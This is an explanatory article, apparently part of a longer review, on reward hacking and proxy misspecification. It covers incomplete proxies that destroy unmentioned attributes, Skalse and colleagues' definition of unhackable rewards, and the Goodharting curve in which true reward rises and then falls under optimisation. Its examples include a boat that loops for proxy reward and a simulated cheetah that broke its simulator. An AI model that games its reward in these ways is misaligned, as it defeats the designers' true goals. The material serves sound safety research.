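One remedy is to limit the robot's impact by requiring it to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. The proxy is true utility with those starting values filled in. It therefore equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so increasing the proxy also increases true utility.

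This rules out harm but does not guarantee benefit. In the recommendation example, holding c at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of budget, which leaves just enough for a = 1. The robot is already in that state, so it can do nothing, and true utility stays at 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A reviewer for NeurIPS thought that this remedy would often be undesirable even if it were easy. It suits a world in which only the robot changes things. If a tree is growing nearby and its height is an unmentioned attribute, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back to keep its height constant.

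### Updating the proxy

The other remedy is to let the human intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the human looks at what has happened so far and then sends a new proxy, resends the previous one, or turns the robot off.

This does not help against the worst possible robot, which could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny amount of revenue before the human can react. The best the human can guarantee against such a robot is zero gain, by turning it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never moves to a state if another possible state has at least as high a proxy value, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less. An efficient robot may still reduce diversity, but only when it needs to do so to increase something the proxy includes.

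Under Theorem 3, the human should build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, with the other attributes fixed at their current values in the formula. If those J are strictly more sensitive than the rest, there is a neighbourhood of the current state in which any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility. The human has to update the proxy before the robot leaves that neighbourhood, which limits the robot's speed. A contributor to the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarises safety research, found it interesting that update frequency matters even when the robot's changes are reversible.

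In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original proxy is the right choice under Theorem 3. The guarantee lasts until a reaches 5, when all four sensitivities are 0.1. A human who turned the robot off at that point would keep a true utility of 20, so the mistake was to keep using the proxy after that.

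Stopping there happens to give the best possible state. In general, the guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, and the best state may still be far away. Combining the two remedies solves this. The human gives the robot a proxy with only the most and the least sensitive attributes, the robot keeps all the others constant, and they repeat this with new pairs. From the same starting point, the robot could first trade diversity against revenue until both are 5, which raises true utility from 16 to 18. It could then do the same with well-being and engagement quality, which raises true utility to 20.

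The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), proves that this procedure always converges to the best state. True utility never falls and has a maximum, so it must converge. In the limit, the robot has used the whole budget and all sensitivities are equal, because otherwise another trade would raise utility. When U is concave and C is convex, such a state is the best possible.

All of this requires the human to know the sensitivities. The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the growing tree pointed out that computing them requires knowing both U and C, and that a human who knew U could give U to the robot. Neth adds that the human must be able to measure every attribute, because different attributes enter the proxy at different times, even though the usual reason for using a proxy is that some attributes can't be measured.

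Neth suggests a less demanding version, in which people optimise the best proxy they have and stop when things start to get worse. They then only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. Even this can be hard, because damage may appear late or have some other cause. The robot must also let people turn it off or change its proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise call essential.

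### How much depends on trade-offs

Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and restated Theorem 2 as something close to a tautology: moving arbitrarily far avoids arbitrary losses only if one can move arbitrarily far without them. This is a little unfair, since the theorem also shows that every incomplete proxy leads the robot in a harmful direction. But the complaint about strict increase is right for the constraint.

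A strictly increasing C means that less of one attribute always leaves room for more of another. But attributes often support each other. For example, unhappy users may leave a platform and take their ad revenue with them. Suppose x is revenue, y is well-being, and the constraint is x² − xy + y² ≤ 25. A robot that maximises revenue then stops at x = 5.8 and y = 2.9, because cutting well-being to 0 would reduce revenue to 5. The proxy still leads to a loss, since true utility, x + y, is 8.7 and could be 10. However, the robot preserves some well-being because it supports revenue. Theorem 1 fails here, since lowering well-being no longer frees any budget.

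The results depend much less on the assumption that true utility is strictly increasing. Neth notes that the proof of Theorem 1 never uses it, and neither does the proof that compactness leads to unlimited loss. The proxy could even track something nobody values. The assumption mainly ensures that a low value of an attribute is bad.

Neth's main criticism is that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and a lower bound of 0, a robot that starts at x = y = 2 raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes any utility function that can never go below some value. Every state that satisfies the constraint then has at least that utility, and the set of these states is unbounded, so it is not compact. Passing x + y through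 an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends would therefore break compactness without changing the ranking of states or the robot's behavior.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. *Minimal Balance* requires that every best state has some unmentioned attribute above its minimum. Under this condition, Theorem 1 implies that a robot that converges misses the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, the robot eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. Neither condition requires unbounded utility.

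Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommendation example, with lower bounds of 0, a state with no well-being can reach a utility of 17.3 if the other three attributes share the budget. This is higher than the starting utility of 16, so Actual Balance fails. The robot still does harm because it also removes diversity.

Including every attribute in the objective does not remove the danger. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that in a bounded world, for every state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, some such proxy ranks that state highest. In the recommendation example, one of these states has revenue at 10 and everything else at 0, for a true utility of 10. A proxy that weighted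 revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the other three attributes would lead to a true utility of about 10.3, well below the 14.1 that the designers got by leaving two attributes out. Cross and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a model without attributes or trade-offs. Their agent has a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, and they measure how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. They compare this agent with one that acts in complete ignorance and one that skilfully maximises an arbitrary reward. An untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent one with a random goal might rearrange the world. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between the results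 of these two kinds of agent. Under their conditions, a highly capable agent avoids catastrophe only if the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. They propose limiting the agent's capabilities instead, and prove that the right limit also produces valuable outcomes. A simple example would be a recommendation system too weak to push a beyond 5, although its designers would have to know where to set the limit.

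## When can a proxy never be hacked?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a robot that pushes its proxy as high as it can. Training algorithms often stop well short of that and settle on mediocre policies, or they jump without warning to new ones. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated cheetah that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. They therefore assume nothing about which policies training will visit, and ask whether any improvement on the proxy, from any starting point, could lower the true reward. If none could, raising the proxy would never make things worse, however well or badly the algorithm worked.

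### The definition

Fix an environment, meaning an MDP without its reward function, and a set Π of policies. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, are *hackable* if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable relative to Π if they rank some pair of policies in Π in strictly opposite order, and *unhackable* otherwise. In the miniature boat race, the racer has a higher true return than the looper but a lower proxy return, so the proxy is hackable.

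Both inequalities are strict, so two policies that tie under either reward function can't make the proxy hackable. An unhackable proxy can therefore give equal returns to policies that the designer ranks differently, and the reverse is also allowed. Two reward functions are *equivalent* on Π if they rank its policies identically, and a reward function is *trivial* on Π if every policy gets the same return. A pair is unhackable whenever the two functions are equivalent or either one is trivial. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

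The definition is symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward doesn't change whether the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues admit that this is counter-intuitive, since only one of the two is the goal. They considered counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy reward increases, but any two policies with different proxy rewards form such a sequence when ordered from lower to higher, so the same pairs of reward functions would be hackable.

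Unhackability is not transitive. A constant reward function is unhackable with respect to every other, so if unhackability were transitive, no two reward functions would ever be hackable. Whether a pair is unhackable also depends on Π, because removing policies can remove the cases that the two functions rank in opposite orders. If the boat could only be a racer or a ferry, the proxy would be unhackable.

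A *simplification* is a special case that treats R₁ and R₂ differently. R₂ simplifies R₁ if it never reverses any of R₁'s strict rankings, keeps all of R₁'s ties, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie.

The terminology changed during 2022. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) wrote of "gameable" and "ungameable" rewards in their ICML workshop paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, and noted that some people use "hacking" more broadly, to include tampering with the reward signal. The later NeurIPS paper and its arXiv version have "Reward Hacking" in their titles, but the NeurIPS proceedings list the paper under the "Gaming" title, above an abstract that uses "hacking" and "unhackable". The mathematical definition is the same under both names.

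### The cleaning robot

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function is a list of three numbers, one for each room in that order, and the robot's return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans. If the robot never randomises, it has eight policies. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], and the designer considers two proxies that leave rooms out.

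| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on it and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true returns are 1 and 2. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable because it and the true reward never rank two rows in strictly opposite orders. It is not a simplification, though, because it breaks a tie between the attic and the kitchen, which are worth the same to the designer but score 1 and 0 on the proxy.

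A designer could also overlook the differences in value between rooms and use the proxy [1, 1, 1], which just counts rooms. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], this proxy is unhackable and a simplification, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy becomes hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together.

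Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a proxy can safely leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail it keeps. This holds in their examples but not in general. Suppose the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [2, 1.5, 1] and the proxy is [2, 1.5, 0]. The proxy leaves out only the kitchen, which matters less than either of the other rooms. Yet the attic alone scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together on the proxy (2 to 1.5) and lower on the true reward (2 to 2.5).

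A proxy that gives the right reward for some rooms and nothing for the rest is unhackable exactly when the unrewarded rooms are together worth no more than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores. The proxy [1, 1, 0] only just meets this condition, because its smallest gap is 1 and the unrewarded room, the kitchen, is worth 1.

### What chance does to a safe proxy

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable over the eight deterministic policies, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing gets an expected 0.5 on both the true reward and the proxy. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

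The proxy can be hacked even if the kitchen is worth only 0.01. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.005 scores 0.005 on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 0.01 on the true reward. Randomising makes arbitrarily small differences between proxy scores possible, so the proxy can be hacked however little the omitted room is worth.

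The simplification fails in the same way. With true reward [1, 1.5, 2] and proxy [1, 1, 1] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, cleaning the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 gives a proxy return of 1.2 and a true return of 1.5. Always cleaning the kitchen gives a lower proxy return of 1 but a higher true return of 2.

In a later forum post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse points out that unhackability is easier to achieve for ordinary functions of a number. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises everywhere, and the ReLU function equals 0 for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Whenever ReLU goes up, tanh goes up too, so ReLU is a safe, cruder version of tanh for choices between definite numbers. This can fail when the options involve chance. An even chance of −10 or 1 has an average ReLU of 0.5 and an average tanh of about −0.12, while a certain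 0.1 scores about 0.1 on both, so the two functions rank these options in opposite order.

### Why two rewards must agree completely

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises these examples. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are also equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if, starting from any policy in it, one can nudge the action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, so on that set a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. (The paper's abstract says that one of two unhackable reward functions must be constant, which leaves out equivalent pairs, such as a reward function and its double.)

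The miniature race shows why. Suppose the designers notice the looper and cut the proxy's reward for staying in the lagoon from 3 to 1.5. The looper's proxy return falls to 1.5, below the racer's 2, so the two reward functions no longer rank any two policies at the corners of the triangle in opposite orders.

A policy inside the triangle can change in more directions. One such policy has occupancies that are an equal mixture of the three corners. Shifting a tenth of the total weight from the racer to the looper, and another tenth from the ferry to the looper, lowers true return by 0.2 because the racer's share falls. Proxy return loses the same 0.2 but gains 0.3 from the looper's larger share, so it rises by 0.1.

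If the two returns rise in different directions across the triangle, some step goes partly along one direction and partly against the other, raising one return and lowering the other. That step is always possible from an interior point, where every direction is available. The proxy therefore can't be hacked only if both returns rise in the same direction, which here requires the proxy to give no reward for staying in the lagoon.

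The proof uses the same idea for policies that lie far apart. Suppose two policies tie on the true reward. From a third policy inside the open set, we can move the same tiny fraction of the way towards each of them, measured in occupancies, and stay inside the set. The two policies we reach also tie on the true reward, because return is linear in occupancies. Inside the open set, policies that tie on one reward must tie on the other, since otherwise a small step would produce opposite rankings. The two nearby policies therefore tie on the proxy, and by linearity the original two do as well. With the same ties and no reversals, the two rewards must rank all policies the same way.

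The proof needs one more step, because an algorithm adjusts action probabilities, and occupancies are not linear in those. Skalse and colleagues prove that every small open set of policies corresponds to a small open set of occupancies. If a policy visits every state, one can recover its action probabilities by dividing each occupancy by the total for that state, so two different policies of this kind never have the same occupancies.

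*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches Theorem 1 by a different argument, which compares the slopes of the two returns as the action probabilities change. Wherever the slopes do not agree in direction, the two returns rank some nearby pair of policies in opposite orders. If the slopes agree in direction throughout an open set, the two rankings agree everywhere. This argument does not need return to be linear in whatever differs between proxy and truth, so it also covers mistakes in a learned simulation of the environment.

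### Why good or nearly deterministic policies are no safer

A designer might not care about reversals among policies that no competent algorithm would learn. Skalse and colleagues consider two ways to exclude such policies. One keeps only policies whose return is within ε of the best. The other keeps only policies that, in every state, take some action with probability at least δ, where δ < 1. Both sets contain open sets, so Theorem 1 applies to both.

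With the original lagoon reward of 3, the looper has the best proxy return. If we allow only policies whose proxy return is within ε = 0.3 of the looper's, one of them has occupancies that are a mix of four fifths the looper's and one fifth the racer's. Its proxy return is 2.8 and its true return is 0.4. Replacing it with the looper raises the proxy return to 3 and lowers the true return to 0. A smaller ε shrinks the triangle of allowed policies around the looper's corner, but the two reward functions still increase in different directions within it.

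Allowing nearly deterministic policies can make a proxy hackable, because a little randomness can break a tie. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], cleaning only the attic and cleaning the attic and kitchen both return 1. If a robot that cleans only the attic also cleans the bedroom 1% of the time, its proxy return rises to 1.01, which beats the robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen. But its true return is also 1.01, while the other robot's is 2.

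Skalse's post adds that staying sufficiently close to a given base policy doesn't avoid the theorem either.

### Finite sets of policies

Theorem 2 is more encouraging, showing that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The set of deterministic policies is finite because these environments have finitely many states and actions.

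The proof starts with the true reward and gradually changes it into its exact negative, along a path that avoids trivial reward functions. Along the way, some strict ranking of two policies must reverse, and it has to become a tie first. When the first such tie occurs, no ranking has reversed yet. The reward function at that point is the proxy needed to prove the theorem.

The cleaning robot gives an example of such a route. It starts at [1, 1, 1], and the reward for the kitchen falls until it reaches zero at [1, 1, 0]. There, cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores the same as cleaning the attic alone. If the kitchen's reward fell below zero, the proxy would penalise cleaning the kitchen and would therefore be hackable.

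The theorem as published requires only two policies with different occupancies, which is not enough. A reward function that ranks two policies the same way as the true reward is equivalent to it, one that ranks them the opposite way is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the occupancies must not all lie on a single line. This is a small repair, since most sets of three or more policies meet the condition.

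Skalse acknowledges in the post that the result is unlikely to help much in practice, because it changes the true reward only slightly. If the cleaning robot can set probabilities only in steps of 1%, it has finitely many policies, but the smallest gap between their scores on the proxy [1, 1, 0] is now 0.01. Leaving out the kitchen is then safe only if the kitchen is worth at most a hundredth as much as either other room. With smaller steps, the kitchen would have to be worth even less.

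An infinite set of policies may also allow an unhackable proxy if it contains no open set. Suppose the allowed policies are the racer and every mixture of the looper and the ferry. With the lagoon reward at 1.5, every such mixture has a true return of 0 and a proxy return of at most 1.5, while the racer has 2 on both, so the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. If the allowed policies are instead the looper and every mixture of the racer and the ferry, the proxy is hackable. An even mixture of the racer and the ferry, which means staying on the course with probability 0.6 and always leaving the lagoon at once, returns 1 on both measures. The looper has a higher proxy return, 1.5, but a lower true return, 0.

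### When a reward can be simplified

A simplification must keep every tie between policies under the true reward, so there may be none even when other unhackable proxies exist. Theorem 3 gives a test for finite sets of policies, which compares two counts. Subtracting one policy's occupancies from those of another with equal true return gives a direction in which behaviour can change without affecting true return. The first count is the number of independent directions of this kind across the whole set. The second is the number of independent directions in which any policies in the set differ. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the first count is smaller than the second by at least two.

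The margin of two comes from the method used to prove Theorem 2, which turns the true reward gradually towards its reverse without passing through a constant. A simplification must be constant along every tied direction. If only one other direction remains, the proxy can only be the true reward rescaled, reversed or flattened to a constant, so the gradual turn requires at least two.

The cleaning robot's policies differ in three directions, one for each room, so the true reward can have at most one tied direction. This assumes the proxy also rewards each room separately.

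| True reward | Ties | Tied directions | Non-trivial simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.5, 2] | None | 0 | Yes, such as [1, 1, 1] |
| [1, 2, 3] | Attic and bedroom together tie with the kitchen | 1 | Yes, such as [0, 1, 1] |
| [1, 1, 1] | All single rooms tie, and so do all pairs of rooms | 2 | No |

The reward that values all three rooms equally is the one that cannot be simplified, because keeping those values equal leaves only their overall scale to change.

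Theorem 3 requires a correction like the one to Theorem 2. Skalse and colleagues count the independent occupancy vectors in the whole set, when they should count the independent differences between them, as above. Occupancies always add up to the same total, so their count is one too high. As written, their test implies that a non-trivial simplification exists for two policies with different returns, but the only possible tie makes the proxy constant. Their corollary, that a simplification exists whenever all the returns are different, likewise holds only if there are at least three policies whose occupancies do not lie on a line.

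The environment can also limit which distinctions between policies a designer can drop. Skalse and colleagues wrote software to examine a world with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of these policies can come from a reward function. A designer can tie two policies in each of those 12 rankings, but any reward function that ties three policies also ties the fourth.

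### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that if the reward for a narrow task is a proxy for people's broader values, the two will be hackable. Designers therefore can't rely on specifying the task without describing everything else that people value. Skalse and colleagues also write that rewards learned from data are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

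The theorem implies the claim about hackability but not the claim about safety. The paper's limitations section calls the definition "arguably too strict" and says that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. For example, with the lagoon reward at 1.5, the boat race is hackable, but the racer still has the highest proxy return, so an algorithm that fully optimised this proxy would end with the best possible true return.

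The main concern in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* is that its definition is symmetric, so a proxy also counts as hackable when some behaviour has a lower proxy return but a higher true return. A dishwashing reward would be hackable because some elaborate behaviour might solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though a robot learning to wash dishes would almost certainly never find it. Simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return are more worrying, because training could pass through them early, while the proxy still looks trustworthy, and then move on to something worse.

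"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" suggests two weaker definitions of unhackability. An approximate version would ignore reversals in which the true returns differ by no more than some ε. A probabilistic version would depend on how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, which requires assumptions about how likely training is to encounter them.

Many proxies that fail the exact definition would meet the approximate one. If the lagoon reward is 0.01, the race is still hackable. But the proxy return differs from the true return only by what the boat earns in the lagoon, which is at most 0.01, so no improvement in the proxy return can lower the true return by more than that. Since the best possible true return is 2, most designers would accept the risk.

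### Have later papers supplied the weaker versions?

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions. It removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scales each reward function to a standard size, and then measures how far apart the results are. Two reward functions that rank all policies identically are at distance zero.

If someone swaps one policy for another that scores at least as well on the proxy, the loss in true return, relative to the range of possible true returns, is at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance between the proxy and the true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls a distance with this kind of guarantee "sound". A small enough STARC distance therefore rules out every reversal larger than a chosen ε, as the approximate definition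 requires. A matching lower bound also holds, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible for some pair of policies. However, the guarantee covers the worst pair of policies in the environment, even if training would never reach it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explicitly defines a tolerance, but for errors in a learned model of the environment. It counts a reversal only if the two policies' returns differ by more than ε under both the real environment and the model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, reversals cannot exceed about 100 times the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. An error of 0.001 therefore allows reversals of at most 0.1, on returns of up to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier rises to 10,000. The paper leaves finer measures to future work.

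*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses another relaxation, which compares the optimised policy with a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

A tolerance still does not define when a loss becomes a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that theorists usually fail to separate suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose two reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the usually much lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people slightly below the first value, while a catastrophe takes them much further towards the second. Hackability has no such scale, since a drop from excellent to good counts as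 much as a drop from good to terrible.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, come closest to considering only the policies that arise during training. They study language models that learn from an automatic checker, or verifier, which accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The proxy is p, the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and the true return is the share of all answers that are correct. If q is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, the true return is p(1 − q).

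Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 during training. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the share of correct answers still improves, from 0.40 to 0.42. If q rises to 0.4, it falls to 0.36, and the policies before and after form a hackable pair. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces such a pair exactly when, at some moment,

p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers are accepted. The proxy never falls during this kind of training, so the order of the two policies matters, and the condition avoids the symmetry that was a problem for Skalse and colleagues.

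Checking the condition requires knowing q, and Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone is not enough to tell whether the verifier is accepting any wrong answers, so someone has to audit the answers separately. Their result also covers only a single smooth training path, without the randomness of real training. The probabilistic version that Skalse and colleagues had in mind would weight reversals by the probability of encountering them across many possible runs, and nobody seems to have worked that out yet.

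## Why does true reward rise and then fall in a Markov decision process?

A hackable proxy may do no harm, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Karwowski and colleagues therefore follow the path that training takes, from random behaviour to the best policy for the proxy. They study a pattern they call Goodharting, in which the true reward rises at first and then falls as the algorithm optimises the proxy harder.

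Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system showed the same pattern because its budget was curved, so each gain in revenue reduced diversity by more than the last. An MDP has no such curve, because the true and proxy returns are both linear in occupancy. Karwowski and colleagues attribute the reversal in an MDP to the edges of the polytope, which force the training path to turn.

### The angle between two rewards

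A reward function on an MDP assigns a number to each state-action pair, so we can treat it as a vector in the same space as the occupancy measures. The angle between two such vectors measures how much the reward functions differ, and it is small when they reward similar behavior.

However, part of each arrow makes no difference. Occupancies have to satisfy one equation per state, because the agent can only leave a state as often as it arrives there. The polytope therefore has only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions in a space of |S||A|. The miniature boat race, for example, has four occupancies, but its triangle has two dimensions. A reward can favour one policy over another only through the part of its arrow that lies along the polytope. The rest cancels out, because the agent gains it on reaching a state and loses it on leaving.

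Karwowski and colleagues remove the idle part with a projection M_τ and define the *projected angle* between R₀ and R₁ as the angle between M_τR₀ and M_τR₁. This angle is one of the STARC distances.

In the race, the true reward is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the proxy is (1, 0, 3, 0), in the order course-stay, course-switch, lagoon-stay, lagoon-switch. The arrows for these two rewards are 72° apart. After projection they become (0.7, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.7, 1.9, −1.3), and the angle widens to 87°. If the designers cut the lagoon reward from 3 to 1.5, the projected angle shrinks to 68°. Both projected angles are below 90°, so a step straight along either proxy's projected arrow also raises the true return.

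### Measuring pressure and the drop

To plot true reward against optimisation, one needs a series of policies that runs from no optimisation to complete optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues use two methods to produce one, each with a setting α that holds the policy close to random behaviour:

- *Maximal causal entropy* finds the best policy for the proxy plus α times the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of how random they are.
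- *Boltzmann rationality* first works out Q*(s, a), the best return available after taking action a in state s. It then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α).

They define the optimisation pressure as λ = e^(−α), which lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent acts completely at random, and at 1 it follows the best policy for the proxy.

The size of the effect is the *normalised drop height*. After rescaling returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, it equals

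(highest true return at any pressure) − (true return at full pressure)

A drop from 0.8 to 0.5 thus has a height of 0.3. Karwowski and colleagues subtract in this order in the main text of the ICLR paper, and it fits their experiments, which count a drop whenever the height is above zero. In the 2023 preprint, and still in an appendix to the ICLR paper, they subtract in the opposite order, which would give every drop a negative height. They also tried four more complicated measures, found that all five were highly correlated, and kept the simplest.

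### Why the path turns

The geometric explanation uses an idealised algorithm called steepest ascent. At every point in the polytope, it moves in the available direction that increases proxy return the most per unit of distance.

If the boat begins by choosing at random between staying and switching in both states, its occupancies are 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. This point is inside the triangle, where every direction is open, so the occupancies move straight along the proxy's projected arrow. Because that arrow is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true return rises too.

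Along this line the boat leaves the lagoon less and less often. Eventually the occupancy for switching out of the lagoon reaches zero, its minimum, and the path meets the edge of the triangle between the racer and the looper. From then on, the path can only follow that edge toward whichever of the two has the higher proxy return.

| Point on the path | Proxy return (lagoon reward 3) | True return | Proxy return (lagoon reward 1.5) | True return |
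|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random boat | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Path reaches the edge | 2.62 | 0.77 | 1.72 | 0.89 |
| Path reaches a corner | 3 (looper) | 0 | 2 (racer) | 2 |

Both proxies lead to the same edge. When the lagoon reward is 3, the path then turns towards the looper and the true return collapses, but when it is 1.5, the path turns the other way and the true return more than doubles. A gradual change in the proxy can therefore change the result suddenly, as happens here when the lagoon reward passes 2.

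Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with their own two-state world and two proxies, only one of which causes true reward to drop. In their table of rewards, the harmless proxy lies halfway between the true reward and the harmful proxy, so the harmless proxy is closer to the true reward. They write that the harmful proxy is closer, but the ordering in the table also agrees better with their theory.

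Larger environments have polytopes with many faces, so the path may turn many times before it reaches a corner. The true return may start to fall at any turn, but only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. This condition is not sufficient. Both versions of the race meet it, but only one Goodharts. The proxy is only about 10° from the perpendicular when the lagoon reward is 3, and 9° when it is 1.5.

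The theory also explains why optimising harder is dangerous. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. If a later direction gained more, the algorithm could have combined it with the current one and climbed faster from the start. The path can therefore only turn further from the direction of the proxy reward, and the further it turns, the further it could also point away from the true reward.

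Real algorithms only approximate steepest ascent, and the approximation can change the result even in a tiny world. With the lagoon reward at 3, maximal causal entropy gives the expected curve, with the true return rising slightly from 0.75 to about 0.76 before falling to 0. Under Boltzmann rationality, the true return never rises. This method takes its values from the best policy for the proxy, under which leaving the course is already the best action, so the boat starts to leave as soon as there is any optimization pressure.

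This second curve has a drop height of 0.375. Karwowski and colleagues state that the drop height is non-zero if and only if the true reward first rises with the proxy and then falls, but the drop height is also positive when the true reward falls from the beginning.

### How often it happens

Karwowski and colleagues looked for drops in four kinds of small environment:

- square grids, from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14, in which an agent moves or waits until it reaches one of two opposite corners;
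- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent beside the edge may slip and fall;
- random environments with between 2 and 512 states, 2 to 4 actions and random transition probabilities;
- branching trees, in which half the final branches end the run and the other half lead back to the root.

For each environment they drew two reward functions at random. Usually the states that end a run had rewards between 0 and 1, and all others had penalties between 0 and 1. They then set a random share of the values to zero, from 10% to 90%. One of the two functions, R₀, served as the true reward. The proxies were ten mixtures of the pair,

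Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

with t between 0 and 1. Small values of t give proxies close to the true reward, and t = 1 gives an unrelated one. They optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure and recorded the true return, repeating everything for four discount factors and for both measures of pressure.

This produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward dropped in 19.3% of them. That fits Karwowski and colleagues' description of Goodharting as "common (albeit not universal)", but they write in their introduction that it occurs "with high probability". The count may also include some proxies for which the true reward fell without ever rising.

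Nearly all the proxies were hackable, yet in the other four fifths of cases an algorithm could optimise the proxy completely without the true reward ever falling. Most drops were small, and their frequency decreased roughly exponentially with size.

Karwowski and colleagues also varied one property of the environment at a time. The angle between proxy and true reward was the best predictor of the drop height, with a correlation of 0.29. With more distant proxies, true reward also peaked earlier, at lower pressure (a correlation of −0.34). Agents that gave more weight to future reward had slightly larger drops. The researchers describe the effect of the number of actions as surprisingly significant, but its correlation with drop height is only −0.06. The number of states made no detectable difference, so they expect the problem in larger environments too.

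The angle matters in the way the theory predicts, but it explains only about 8% of the variation. Much of the rest presumably depends on which faces the path hits, and the angle alone doesn't determine that.

### Stopping before the turn

The designer sees the proxy return but not the true return, so they can't tell a harmful turn from a harmless one. Karwowski and colleagues assume the designer also knows an upper limit θ on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward. The true reward could then be anything in a cone of width θ around the proxy.

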